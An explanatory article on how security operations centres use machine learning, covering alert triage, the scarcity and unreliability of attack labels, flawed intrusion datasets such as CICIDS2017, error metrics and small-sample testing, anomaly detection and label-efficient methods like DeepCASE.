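# Machine Learning in Security Operations: Scarce Labels, Adaptive Attackers and Limited Analyst Time

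## What does a security operations centre do, and where does machine learning fit in?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts, investigates signs of attack and responds to the attacks it confirms. Some organisations run their own SOC and others hire an outside firm. In small businesses and colleges, the work often falls to IT staff alongside their other duties. According to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research company MITRE, there are thousands of SOCs, and no two are organised in exactly the same way. Their work varies less, and John Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, divides it into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats, triage, investigation and response. An alert is a notice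 from a rule or model that some activity may be an attack. Triage is the first examination of an alert and ends in closing or escalating it.

Security operations centres use machine learning because there is too much data for people to read. A midsized enterprise platform easily generates tens of millions of log lines a day, according to *AI 2*, a 2016 paper by Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues on a detection system that learns from analysts. Software therefore has to pick out the few records that deserve a person's attention. For a long time it mainly used rules that experts wrote by hand. Machine learning replaces or supplements those rules with a statistical model fitted to past records.

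### One login, from log line to response

Suppose an accountant in Bellevue, Washington, signs in to the company's cloud account at nine in the morning, creating a record. In a sample that Microsoft publishes for its identity service, Entra, the record contains the time, the user's name, the network (IP) address, the application, the operating system and browser, the city with its coordinates, and a code for the result. Forty minutes later, a second record shows another successful sign-in to the same account, this time from Singapore. Neither record looks malicious by itself, so a person or program has to compare the two to notice that something may be wrong.

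The comparison usually takes place in a security information and event management platform (SIEM), which collects logs from across the organisation and runs rules and queries over them. Engineers first have to make the logs comparable. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of one source that names a field "src_ip" and another that names it "sourceAddress", and warns about logs from different time zones. In the accountant's case, an eight-hour error in the timestamps could make a real flight look impossible. The logs also have to be complete. If only ten of an organisation's twelve directory servers (the machines that check passwords) send their logs to the SIEM, logins through the other two will not appear there.

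Much of the remaining data comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on laptops and servers and records program launches, the commands users type, network connections and downloads. A companion guide from the Australian agency and its partners, *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* (2025), ranks these records first among the logs to collect. One reason, according to MITRE, is that endpoint data generally shows more clearly than network traffic whether an intrusion took place.

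Endpoint alerts are also the signal that the largest share of SOCs act on. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 security staff about their teams. Endpoint alerts trigger a response at 86 per cent of teams, automated SIEM alerts at 78 per cent and user reports at 77 per cent. These figures don't measure the share of attacks that each kind of signal reveals, but they show that user reports are still part of detection.

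A fixed rule can catch the accountant's two logins by raising an alert whenever the travel speed they imply is faster than an airliner's. Bellevue and Singapore are about 13,000 kilometres apart, so one person would have had to travel at nearly 20,000 kilometres an hour. Microsoft calls this pattern impossible travel. The rule needs no information about the accountant, but this also makes it prone to false alerts. Many companies route staff traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a login seem to come from another continent.

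Microsoft's "atypical travel" detection uses sign-in history to check whether a location is unusual for a particular user. It ignores obvious false alarms, such as VPNs and places from which colleagues regularly sign in. Because new users have no history, the detection has a learning period for each of them of 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes first. A related detection, which compares the device, browser and network address with the user's past sign-ins, stays off for at least the first five days.

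Once the alert fires, it joins a queue. Most SOCs sort their analysts into tiers, as Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *'Give Me Structure'*, describe. Tier 1 analysts, typically junior, see every alert first and decide whether it is "interesting" enough to pass upwards. Some organisations hand this first look to a contractor. The evidence a tier 1 analyst weighs falls into four categories:

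- relevance: whether the alert concerns a system that the SOC protects and a threat that could affect it
- additional alerts: whether the same alert has fired before, or others have fired around it
- context: what the affected machine or account normally does
- attack evidence: signs of an attack, and of whether it succeeded

Most of the work of investigating a suspicious login is checking its context. Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risk tells the analyst to compare the application, device, location, IP address and browser with the user's past activity, and then to ask the user about the login. It warns that an intruder may control the user's email or chat, so the analyst should ask through another channel. If the user was travelling, or the address belongs to the company's VPN, the analyst closes the alert.

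Kersten and colleagues found that analysts rely heavily on tacit knowledge in these checks and differ in how they examine the same alert. The researchers developed a step-by-step procedure with senior staff at a commercial SOC and tested it on ten of the SOC's tier 1 analysts, each of whom judged 80 alerts. Those who followed the procedure were 2.5 times more likely to reach an accurate verdict than those who worked in their usual way. A verdict counted as accurate if it matched the judgement of a more senior analyst. That standard is reasonable but is still a person's opinion, as are most of the verdicts from which detectors learn.

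Suppose the accountant is at a desk in Bellevue and knows nothing about the login from Singapore. The tier 1 analyst escalates the alert, and a tier 2 analyst investigates the whole incident, checking whether the intruder downloaded files or set up a rule to forward the accountant's mail, and whether other accounts show logins from the same address. The centre responds by resetting the password, cancelling the account's open sessions and, if the intruder could reset the password again, blocking the account. Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders who have set off no alert.

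Software can take some of these steps by itself. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform carries out a prepared list of actions, or playbook, when a given kind of event occurs. It can match the speed of an automated attack, but the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that a badly configured platform may treat normal behaviour as an attack and cut off a legitimate user or service.

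In the last step, which matters most for machine learning, the analyst records a verdict. Microsoft offers three. "Confirm compromised" means the attack was real, and "Confirm safe" means the detection was wrong. "Dismiss" means the detection was right about the activity, but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as a penetration test that the company had ordered. Security staff constantly see alerts of this last kind, which are called benign triggers.

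Microsoft uses analysts' verdicts to improve its detections. When an analyst confirms a user as safe, the system goes back to learning what is normal for that user, but when an analyst dismisses the risk, it keeps watching for the same pattern. A recorded judgement that an event was malicious or benign is called a label, and a careless label can train a detector to make mistakes.

### Raising alerts and screening them

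In this sequence, machine learning can raise alerts from raw data, as the atypical-travel detection does, or screen alerts that already exist. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications and divides screening into four parts. Filtering removes alerts that are very probably benign before an analyst sees them. Prioritisation ranks the rest. Correlation joins alerts that belong to one attack, so that the Singapore login, the new mail-forwarding rule and the large download reach the analyst as a single case. Generative models help the analyst interpret the case, for example by drafting a summary.

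Screening can only catch attacks that raised an alert, and it can lose some of those. If a filter suppresses the Singapore alert, the company misses an attack that its own software had detected. A claim that machine learning "reduces alerts by 90 per cent" therefore means little without the number of real attacks among the alerts removed.

Most SOCs now use machine learning or other AI. In Crowley's survey, 79 per cent of respondents use such tools, but only 36 per cent have made them a defined part of the SOC's work. The largest group, 38 per cent, use vendors' products without customising them, while 31 per cent customise existing tools and 20 per cent build their own. Many analysts therefore work with models built into a vendor's product, and they may know little about the data used to train them.

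### Two kinds of detector

A supervised detector is a model trained on labelled examples of attacks and benign activity. Training starts by turning logs into numbers. Veeramachaneni and colleagues computed 24 numbers per user per day, including event counts and measures of the time between actions. Such a number might be how many places a user signed in from in the past day, which for the accountant would be two instead of the usual one. The training procedure then looks for the combination of numbers that best separates the examples labelled as attacks from the rest. With good labels, the model can be precise, but it has learned to recognise only attacks that resemble those in its training data.

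An anomaly detector learns what is usual, without needing attack labels, and flags what departs from it. Microsoft's comparison of a sign-in with the user's past devices and locations works this way. An anomaly detector can flag a new method of attack if it looks unusual in the data, but it will also flag harmless changes, such as an employee buying a new phone or going on holiday. Veeramachaneni and colleagues describe how false alarms can wear analysts out until they stop trusting the system and the organisation goes back to handwritten rules, which miss many attacks and which attackers learn to sidestep.

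### How to count a detector's errors

Suppose 1,000 sign-ins reach a detector, ten of them are attacks, and the detector flags 40.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign events | 32 | 958 | 990 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 per cent. Some authors call it the true positive rate or the detection rate. The false positive rate is the share of benign events that the detector flags, here 32 of 990, or about 3.2 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged events that are attacks, here 8 of 40, or 20 per cent. The base rate is the share of all examined events that are attacks, here 10 of 1,000, or 1 per cent.

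Four out of five alerts in this example waste the analyst's time, even though the false positive rate is only 3.2 per cent, because benign events far outnumber attacks. The imbalance is worse in real networks, where attacks are generally fewer than one event in a thousand. It also makes overall accuracy a poor guide. This detector classifies about 96.6 per cent of events correctly, but one that never raised an alert would classify about 99 per cent correctly.

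The denominator of the false positive rate also depends on the task. Ndichu and colleagues, who study screening, calculate the rate over benign alerts and leave out benign events that never caused an alert. If a filter let through 8 of the 32 false alarms in the table, its false positive rate would be 25 per cent by that definition and 0.8 per cent over all 990 benign events. Benign triggers are also ambiguous. A vendor may count the penetration test as a correct detection, but under the definition of precision above it is a false alarm because it was not an attack.

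A working SOC also cannot fill in the whole table, because its analysts examine only the 40 flagged events. They can calculate precision from those, but the two missed attacks among the other 960 events stay unknown unless they are discovered some other way, so recall remains an estimate. Veeramachaneni and colleagues point out that unreported attacks enter the data as legitimate activity, and a model trained on those data learns to treat them as legitimate.

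### Three limits

Three problems limit all of these detectors. Few organisations have labelled examples of past attacks, so a supervised detector often has little to learn from. Attackers change their behaviour, so a model that recognised last year's methods may miss newer ones. And analysts can investigate only a small number of alerts a day. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described most of these problems in 2010, when they asked why machine learning was so rare in working intrusion detection. In 2016, Veeramachaneni and colleagues named all three together as the problem their system was meant to solve.

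These limits are connected. Labelling takes analyst time, because somebody had to check the accountant's device, read the logs and decide whether the Singapore login was malicious before it could become a training example. Attackers also make labels go out of date. If the intruder connects through an address in Bellevue next time, the new record will look little like the one the analyst labelled.

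## Why do so few organisations have labelled attack data?

A supervised detector needs many examples of attacks, but an organisation may suffer only two or three successful ones a year. One of the few detailed public counts comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research facility at the University of Illinois with thousands of servers, more than 17,000 active users and a nine-person SOC. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115.6 million alerts that NCSA's network monitoring software raised between April 2018 and July 2022. Over roughly the same four years, the SOC confirmed 11 successful attacks.

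The researchers call an attack "true" only if it compromised a system or caused damage. In seven of the 11 true attacks, the intruder got in through an existing user's account. The researchers also worked out what triggered each of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards, when the SOC had better rules and automatic blocking.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| True attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
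| Attack attempt (malicious, but it failed) | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

About one alert in 13,000, or 1,114 in total, belonged to a true attack. These alerts came from only three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them.

The figures come from a single, unusual site. Parts of NCSA's network are open to researchers everywhere, so a connection from abroad is less suspicious there than at a bank. The data also exclude endpoint software alerts, which Yang and colleagues could not obtain. The shares for attempts and benign triggers are minimums, because the researchers counted only clear cases. Another SOC would find different percentages, but probably also very few true attacks.

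### Rare attacks and hidden ones

The data from a second SOC contained no security incidents at all. *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, 2025) used 24.5 million alerts from the network of an educational institution, covering about five weeks in 2022. To test an alert classifier, the researchers had to replay recorded traffic from ten successful attacks, which produced 616 alerts. When they split the data by date, every attack alert fell into the test portion, so they copied some into the training portion. They acknowledge that this may inflate the classifier's scores. The copying did not invalidate their comparison of different versions of the data, but they say the scores do not show how well the classifier would work in practice.

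Some attacks also go unnoticed. At NCSA, four of the 11 true attacks set off no relevant network alert. Account owners discovered two of them, and the SOC learned of the remaining two from other tools or outside parties, such as a mailing list for network administrators. The monitoring software mostly reacted to what intruders did after breaking in, such as scanning other machines. It missed intruders who took only a few credentials or meeting notes.

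In the attack with 1,101 alerts, the alerts came from what the intruder did after breaking in. In November 2021, someone connected to a Postgres database server at NCSA through an account that had no password, which raised no alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the intruder used the server to scan 250 outside machines, and more than a thousand followed during attempts to log in elsewhere. An intruder who had done neither might have kept access to the server for months.

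Nobody knows how many intruders went unnoticed. Their activity appears in the data either as benign or among the 3.4 million alerts of unknown cause. If one in a thousand of those alerts came from an undiscovered attack, the data would contain three times as many unlabelled attack alerts as labelled ones.

### From an incident report to a labelled log line

When a SOC discovers an attack, it writes a report. Before the attack can be used to train a detector, somebody has to work out which log lines it produced. NCSA had 227 reports on true attacks from the past 20 years, mostly in free text. Two researchers needed one to two months to extract the basic facts, and many were missing. Only 67 per cent of the reports included the attacker's network address, and only 54 per cent included the time the attack began.

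Nobody can reliably match a report to alerts without an address and a time, and the match can fail even with both. For two of the 11 recent attacks, the reports indicate that network alerts had fired, but the log entries were gone. The monitoring software also summarises scans to save space, so a scan of 200 machines becomes one alert that doesn't list them. As a result, only 7.5 million of the 14.4 million alerts included the victim's address. Yang and colleagues recovered many of the missing addresses from NCSA's full connection logs, but this is possible for only two years, after which the SOC deletes the logs.

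The work also takes time from people who have little to spare. Among 28 attacks since 2016 with usable dates, an average of 53 days passed before the SOC finished its investigation. Where reports recorded who took part, 65 per cent of attacks needed at least two analysts.

Benign alerts are no easier to label, because the labeller has to know the site. Two NCSA analysts went through the alert categories with the researchers and listed approved scanners, old systems with weak encryption, and joint projects that host outside websites on NCSA's addresses. Sometimes they had to ask a user or an administrator. Much of this knowledge was not written down. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking system. An outside expert would reasonably have labelled it malicious.

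General expertise is scarce too. Classifying network traffic takes specialised knowledge, and experts still do much of it by hand, according to *Datasets are not Enough* (Guerra, Catania and Veas, 2021), a survey of labelling methods. *ESAFE* (McShea, Wright and colleagues, 2021), which describes a detection system for large companies, notes that these experts have no settled definition of an intrusion to apply. Ordinary traffic is so noisy that even normal activity is hard to label.

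### Why organisations don't pool their labels

A hundred organisations with a handful of attacks each could pool hundreds of examples, but confidentiality usually prevents this. Network records can reveal employees' behaviour, customers' data and the organisation's own weaknesses. According to Guerra and colleagues, the organisations best able to publish good data worry about exposing sensitive information, and often consider anonymising it too expensive. In *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, a doctoral thesis on network intrusion detection, Flood (2025) adds that collecting real traffic on a large scale would almost certainly break privacy laws.

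NCSA was unusually open, but its data stayed on the SOC's server, where a SOC member supervised the analysis. The public release covers one month of alerts and omits IP addresses and traffic content. This protects users, but it also removes the addresses the researchers had used to connect alerts with attacks.

Pooling labels would also help less than one might expect from the number of labels gained. An alert that is harmless at NCSA because of a joint project may be a sign of attack at another organisation. A shared label is useful only if the facts behind it are shared too, and those facts are often the most sensitive part.

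### "Malicious or benign" is too coarse

Most training data have two labels, malicious and benign, and an attack attempt fits neither well. If NCSA labelled its blocked attempts as malicious, the malicious class would contain about 3,500 failed attempts for every alert from a true attack. Almost 97 per cent of those attempts were network scans, so the detector would mainly learn to recognise scans, which the SOC already blocks automatically. If NCSA labelled the attempts as benign, the detector would learn to ignore scans, including those that come before a break-in. About a month before the Postgres attack, the same intruder had scanned NCSA on five different days. Each scan raised an alert, but none drew attention.

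The choice also changes the test results. If attempts count as attacks, the base rate among NCSA's alerts is at least 27 per cent; otherwise it is about 0.01 per cent. If a detector flags 1,000 alerts, of which 700 are failed attempts and one is a true attack, its precision is 70 per cent under the first definition and 0.1 per cent under the second.

Benign triggers cause a different problem, because what makes them benign is often missing from the log. In earlier interviews, analysts had named them as the main source of false alarms. At NCSA, security firms hired by the SOC to test its defences caused 2.7 million alerts. Most came in early 2022, when both the testers and attackers were scanning for a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library. The analysts told the two apart by checking the testers' addresses, so a detector trained without those addresses would get nearly identical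 examples with opposite labels. Including the addresses would help at NCSA, but the detector would then be memorising which firms NCSA hires, which wouldn't help other organisations.

Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that datasets label successful attacks, attempts and benign triggers separately. This is sensible, but it makes the shortage more visible, because most examples labelled malicious in a two-label dataset are reclassified as attempts. It also requires someone to establish whether each attack succeeded.

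The most readily available labels are the SOC's records of what it did with each alert, but these are an unreliable guide to whether the alert was malicious. An analyst may close an alert because it was harmless, because the attack failed or because a colleague is already handling the case. Analysts also disagree, as Kersten and colleagues found. Automatic actions are no more reliable as labels. NCSA's blocking system was designed to act only on high-confidence signatures, yet 39 per cent of the alerts it blocked were benign triggers. Labelling every blocked alert as malicious would have mislabelled 2.5 million alerts.

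### Simulated attacks in public datasets

Researchers without access to a SOC usually rely on public datasets, most of which are simulated. Of the 17 automatic labelling methods that Guerra and colleagues reviewed, 11 used synthetic traffic. In a common method, researchers build a test network, launch an attack at a known time and label everything that passes between attacker and victim during that window as malicious. Labelling then takes almost no work, because nobody has to examine the traffic.

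Some teams collect real attacks with honeypots, decoy machines that no legitimate user has reason to contact, so they can treat all traffic to them as malicious. But because honeypots have no ordinary users, they can't show what a stolen account looks like among thousands of legitimate ones. Most of NCSA's intruders got in using stolen accounts.

The best-studied simulation is CICIDS2017, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built to correct the faults of older datasets. It contains about 2.8 million flows, each meant to summarise one network connection. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, went back to the raw traffic and found errors at almost every stage:

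- **Cutting traffic into flows.** A connection under TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, normally closes when both sides have signalled that they are finished. The institute's software stopped at the first signal and treated the leftover packets as a new flow with the same label. These fragments made up 25.9 per cent of the dataset.
- **Labelling by time and address.** Many "attack" flows contained no attack. In the botnet simulation, for example, the attacker's control server rejected two out of three connections from infected machines, and the dataset counted the rejected connections as botnet traffic.
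- **Running the attacks.** The largest attack class used a tool that is supposed to overload a web server by holding connections open. The version in the simulation asked the server to close them.

The researchers rebuilt or relabelled more than 20 per cent of the data. They then trained one random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the original data and another on the corrected data. Both were 99 per cent accurate overall, which helps explain why so many users had missed the errors. But the results for individual attack types were very different, with recall on botnet traffic rising from 45 to 99 per cent. The classifier trained on the original data had learned to recognise failed connections instead of the botnet.

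*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) later reported many previously undocumented errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, and said that these challenge the findings of numerous publications. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists three repaired versions of the two datasets. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) still counts CICIDS2017 among the most used benchmarks, though it works with a corrected release. The study removed duplicates and contradictory labels, which left 104 flows of attacks on web applications, and it excluded two other attack types that had only 36 and 11 flows.

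Repairs cannot make the simulation realistic. About 20 per cent of the flows in the original CICIDS2017 are labelled as attacks, whereas at NCSA true attacks made up 0.01 per cent of alerts, which are already a small, suspicious-looking selection from the traffic. The simulated data are also too easy to classify. Flood measured the complexity of several intrusion datasets and found it minimal, even compared with simple benchmarks from other fields. A high score on such data may show only that the simulated attacks were easy to tell from the simulated office work.

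### Real verdicts at Microsoft's scale

A large vendor can get around some of these obstacles because it sees the alerts of thousands of customers. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) introduced GUIDE, a dataset of one million incidents (groups of related alerts) from 6,100 organisations over two weeks. The customers' own analysts had graded each incident as a true positive, a false positive or a "benign positive" (roughly a benign trigger).

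GUIDE contains real incidents rather than simulated attacks, but its labels are still triage decisions. The grade "benign positive" has no standard definition, and analysts use it inconsistently, even within one SOC. When Freitas and Gharib trained a model to predict the grades, 81 per cent of its errors in one region involved benign positives, which they attribute mainly to the missing definition. None of the three grades is specifically for failed attacks. Analysts also leave some kinds of incident ungraded, so a model trained on the grades learns little about those kinds.

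The model gave a different grade to 220 of the 1,149 incidents that analysts had graded as true positives, or 19 per cent. The paper calls this rare, at 2.4 per cent, but that figure is a share of all 9,160 incidents in the test. Some of the 220 may be analysts' mistakes that the model got right, but this can't be determined from the data.

Microsoft has since had security experts produce better labels. For *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026), the experts went through the queues of 499 organisations in GUIDE and ranked the 20 most urgent incidents in each, 9,980 in all. These labels record how urgent an incident is rather than whether it is a real attack, and a real attack can be less urgent than others in the queue. Expert rankings are expensive, so the team used them only for testing.

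The results also show that a method can score better on a fixed dataset than in live use. On GUIDE, 98.9 per cent of the incidents that a simple ranking formula placed in its top ten were also in the experts' top ten. On live customer queues, the same formula scored 79.3 per cent. Freitas and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because GUIDE records an earlier set of detectors and live queues have since become noisier. The lower figure is more relevant to a SOC choosing a product today.

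### How much can 11 attacks prove?

Having few attacks limits testing as much as training. Suppose NCSA tested a new detector on its 11 true attacks and it caught them all. Its recall in the test would be 100 per cent, but a weaker detector could get the same score by luck. If a detector catches a share *r* of attacks in the long run, and the attacks are independent, its chance of catching all 11 is *r*¹¹, which is about 5 per cent when *r* = 0.76. The perfect score therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that recall is above about 76 per cent, so the detector could still miss almost one attack in four.

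NCSA's existing network alerts detected seven of the 11 attacks, or 64 per cent. The standard exact method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 31 to 89 per cent, which corresponds to a miss rate of between about one attack in nine and two in three.

Even this interval is optimistic, because it covers only discovered attacks. Calculating it also meant treating the seven successes and four failures as results from one fixed set of detection rules, but the rules changed as the attacks came in. After an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency without triggering a network alert, the SOC wrote new rules, and an alert later caught another case of mining.

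Counting alerts instead of attacks makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. A detector that flagged the 1,101 alerts from the Postgres attack and missed the other 13 attack alerts in the table above would have a recall of 98.8 per cent by alert, with a naive interval of 98.0 to 99.4 per cent. But it would have caught only one of the three attacks, and the interval for recall by attack runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. The second calculation is right because the 1,101 alerts all come from the same intruder on the same night.

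Alerts from one attack can also leak between training and testing. If a team splits its alerts at random, some of the Postgres alerts will land on each side, and the detector will be tested on an attack it was trained on. Keeping all the alerts from an attack on the same side avoids this, but leaves few attacks for testing. With seven attacks for training and four for testing, a perfect score would show only that recall is above 47 per cent. A team can instead train on ten attacks, test on the eleventh and repeat this for each attack. Every attack is then used for both training and testing, but there are still only 11 results.

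A detector would have to catch 29 attacks without missing any to show with 95 per cent confidence that its recall is at least 90 per cent, and 59 to show that it is at least 95 per cent. At a rate of 11 attacks in four years, NCSA would need more than ten years to see 29 attacks and more than twenty to see 59, and by then many of the early examples would be out of date. Replayed attacks can make up the shortfall, as they did for Teuwen and colleagues, but the result then applies only to the attacks that the testers chose.

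The false positive rate is much easier to measure than recall, because every organisation has many benign events. A vendor can therefore quote a precise false positive rate beside a recall figure based on a dozen attacks. So a buyer should ask how many separate attacks the test included.

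## What can be learned from few labels or none?

An organisation with two or three labelled attacks still has millions of records of ordinary activity. An anomaly detector learns from those records alone and scores each new event by how badly it fits them.

### Scoring what doesn't fit

Reconstruction error is a common score of this kind. In normal data, features tend to rise and fall together, so a model can compress a record into fewer numbers and then rebuild it with little loss. A record that breaks the usual pattern comes out distorted. If **x** is the record and **x̂** the rebuilt version, the score is the sum of the squared differences:

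error(**x**) = ‖**x̂** − **x**‖² = (x̂₁ − x₁)² + (x̂₂ − x₂)² + (x̂₃ − x₃)² + …

Principal component analysis, the simplest way to do this, computes **x̂** = WᵀW**x**. The matrix W holds the directions in which normal data vary most. Multiplying by W compresses the record, and multiplying by Wᵀ rebuilds it.

Suppose a detector records three features of the accountant's day: files opened, emails sent and megabytes downloaded. It measures each in standard deviations above the accountant's average. If all three rise and fall equally with the accountant's workload, W needs only one direction, and rebuilding a record replaces each value with the mean of the three.

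| Day | Files | Emails | Download | Each rebuilt value | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Busy day at work | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Intruder downloads an archive | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 6.00 |
| Accountant sets up a new laptop | 0.3 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 6.66 |
| Intruder copies the pattern of a busy day | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.02 |

Anomaly detection assumes that attacks are rare in the training data and look different from the rest of it. But a new laptop can get the highest anomaly score, while a careful intruder scores no higher than a legitimate user on a busy day. In that case, no threshold separates the attacks from normal activity.

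The same thing happens with real data. Lin, Guo and Chen (2024), in *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model*, collected commands that users had typed on about 100,000 cloud machines. They trained a language model to turn each command into a list of numbers, then calculated the command's reconstruction error. A command that scanned every port of another machine had an error of about 230, one of the ten highest among 10 million test commands. But some harmless commands also had high errors, including one that moved many files with complicated names and one that printed a long string of nonsense.

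### Sommer and Paxson's objection

Sommer and Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning is much better at finding similarity than novelty. An online shop recommends products that resemble earlier purchases, and a spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal behaviour and has to treat everything unlike them as anomalous. That would be safe if the training data covered nearly all normal behaviour, but network traffic varies too much for that.

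*DUPIN* (Bae, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a model trained on benign activity can confuse "unusual" with "malicious" in both directions. Google Drive splits a large download into several files, so the model learns that a burst of new files is normal and may miss an attacker who downloads a set of backdoor files. A software update can also produce harmless behaviour that the model has never seen, which raises an alert.

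Even when an alert is correct, an analyst still has to work out what caused it. The score of 6.66 in the table shows that the day was unusual, but not whether somebody stole the account or its owner bought a laptop. Sommer and Paxson called the difference between a detector's output and a report that an operator can act on the "semantic gap". The gap is much smaller for a rule such as impossible travel, because the rule's name describes the suspicion.

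McShea and colleagues met this problem when building their system for large companies. They wrote small rules for individual log events, such as "abandoned logon attempt", which means two failed logins with no success within a set time. They then grouped the results into possible attacks. Analysts found groups formed from the data alone hard and sometimes impossible to interpret. Groups built from descriptions of known attacks made sense to analysts, but would miss highly novel attacks. The researchers therefore recommended using both, which means accepting some alerts that nobody can readily explain.

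Sommer and Paxson's main advice for using machine learning in intrusion detection was to look for something narrower than "anomalies". Lecture notes from Stanford that draw on their paper recommend reducing the system's scope, preferring classification to outlier detection, and giving analysts extra information to speed up inspection. Microsoft's atypical-travel detection fits this advice, because the analyst knows what its alerts mean and knowledge of the site rules out many harmless cases. However, it covers only one kind of behaviour, and engineers have to build a separate detector for each other kind.

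A model also has to learn what is normal from the site itself. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) compared models trained on one network dataset and tested on three others. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by an average of 28 per cent for anomaly detectors and 56 per cent for supervised models. None of the anomaly detectors worked well for every pair of networks.

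### Using existing rules as labels

Most SOCs already have imperfect labels in the output of their detection rules. The survey *Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes these labels as noisy but valuable, because they contain experts' prior knowledge. In weak supervision, engineers run the rules over past logs, combine the results into a provisional label for each event, and train a model on those labels.

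A model trained on labels from rules may learn more than the rules contain. Suppose a rule flags every login from a list of suspicious addresses. A model given the device, hour and browser of those logins might learn that many share an odd browser version, and then flag logins from that version at new addresses. But if the model is also given the address, the easiest way to reproduce the labels is to memorise the list. A model that does this will score very well on a test that uses the rule's labels and catch nothing that the rule misses.

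Lin and colleagues tested for this by separately examining what their model detected but its source of labels, a commercial intrusion detection product, did not. They trained a small classifier on the product's labels, on top of an unchanged language model, and set the threshold low enough to catch almost everything the product caught. On average, 83 per cent of the additional detections were real intrusions, including all of the top 100. For example, the product detected a disguised command launched through Java but missed a similar one launched through Python, which the classifier caught.

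The classifier found few intrusions that the product had missed. The researchers estimated that the product had already found 97.4 per cent of the intrusions among the classifier's alerts. They also assumed that every alert from the product was correct when they calculated the overall precision of more than 99 per cent.

In another version of the model, the researchers adjusted the language model itself to give high reconstruction errors to commands the product had flagged. This version came closer to reproducing the product's own detections, with only about 200 other commands scoring as high. Of its 1,000 highest-ranked new detections, 54 per cent were real intrusions, compared with 95 per cent for the classifier.

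The absence of an alert is also weak evidence that an event was benign. When Lin and colleagues classified commands by their nearest neighbours in the training data, they got better results by comparing each command only with known malicious ones. They ignored neighbours labelled benign because the product might have missed them. This method could not help detect an attack that resembled nothing the product had flagged. The same limit applied when McShea and colleagues generalised a SOC's existing rules. The new versions caught similar behaviour, with slightly more false positives, but did not address unseen attacks.

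### Labelling groups instead of single events

An analyst's verdict is more useful if it applies to hundreds of events. *DeepCASE* (Van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) groups events that occurred in similar circumstances, so that an analyst can label a whole group after checking a few members. The circumstances matter because many warning signs are harmless alone. A link to a newly registered website may lead to a start-up's site, and a program that contacts a server at regular intervals may be checking for updates. But if both occur on one machine within an hour, together with a suspicious download, they look like an infection.

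DeepCASE works in four steps:

1. For each security event, the software collects up to ten earlier events from the same device, going back no more than a day.
2. A neural network tries to predict the event from the earlier ones. It gives each earlier event an attention weight, which measures how much the prediction relied on it.
3. The software adds up the weights for each type of event and groups sequences with nearly identical totals. A group must contain at least five sequences.
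4. An analyst examines ten sequences from each group and gives the group the highest risk level among them. Later sequences that match the group receive its label automatically.

If the network cannot predict an event with enough confidence, or too few similar sequences exist, the event goes to an analyst.

Van Ede and colleagues tested the system on 10.5 million security events from 20 organisations over five months. The first month's two million events produced 1,642 groups. An analyst would have had to examine about 127,000 sequences from that month, 16,420 from the groups and the rest one by one. Over the following months, the system classified 87 per cent of events automatically. It cut the number of events to inspect by 90.5 per cent, counting the new groups that analysts would have labelled along the way.

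That reduction still left people with roughly 670,000 of the later months' seven million or so events to inspect, or some 270 a day for each organisation. A much simpler method, showing repeats of the same event as one alert a day, cut the workload by 88 per cent. DeepCASE's main advantage was that it underestimated risk far less often. The simple method gave 1.34 per cent of events too low a risk level, whereas DeepCASE did so for 47 of the 6.1 million events that it classified automatically, or less than 0.001 per cent.

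Most of those 6.1 million events were informational, which makes the percentage look especially small. Among events of medium risk or higher, DeepCASE underrated about one in 800. That is still a good result, but it depends on the labels. A triage system had selected the 2.7 million events likely to belong to attacks, and the other 7.8 million counted as harmless. If the triage system missed an attack, DeepCASE would be scored as correct for missing it too.

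No analysts used DeepCASE in the experiment. The researchers used data from real organisations and simulated analysts' decisions with the recorded labels. They calculated the workload reduction without measuring analysts' mistakes or the time analysts would need for each sequence. Ndichu and colleagues nevertheless place the study in their strongest evidence category, which is for field trials with analysts taking part.

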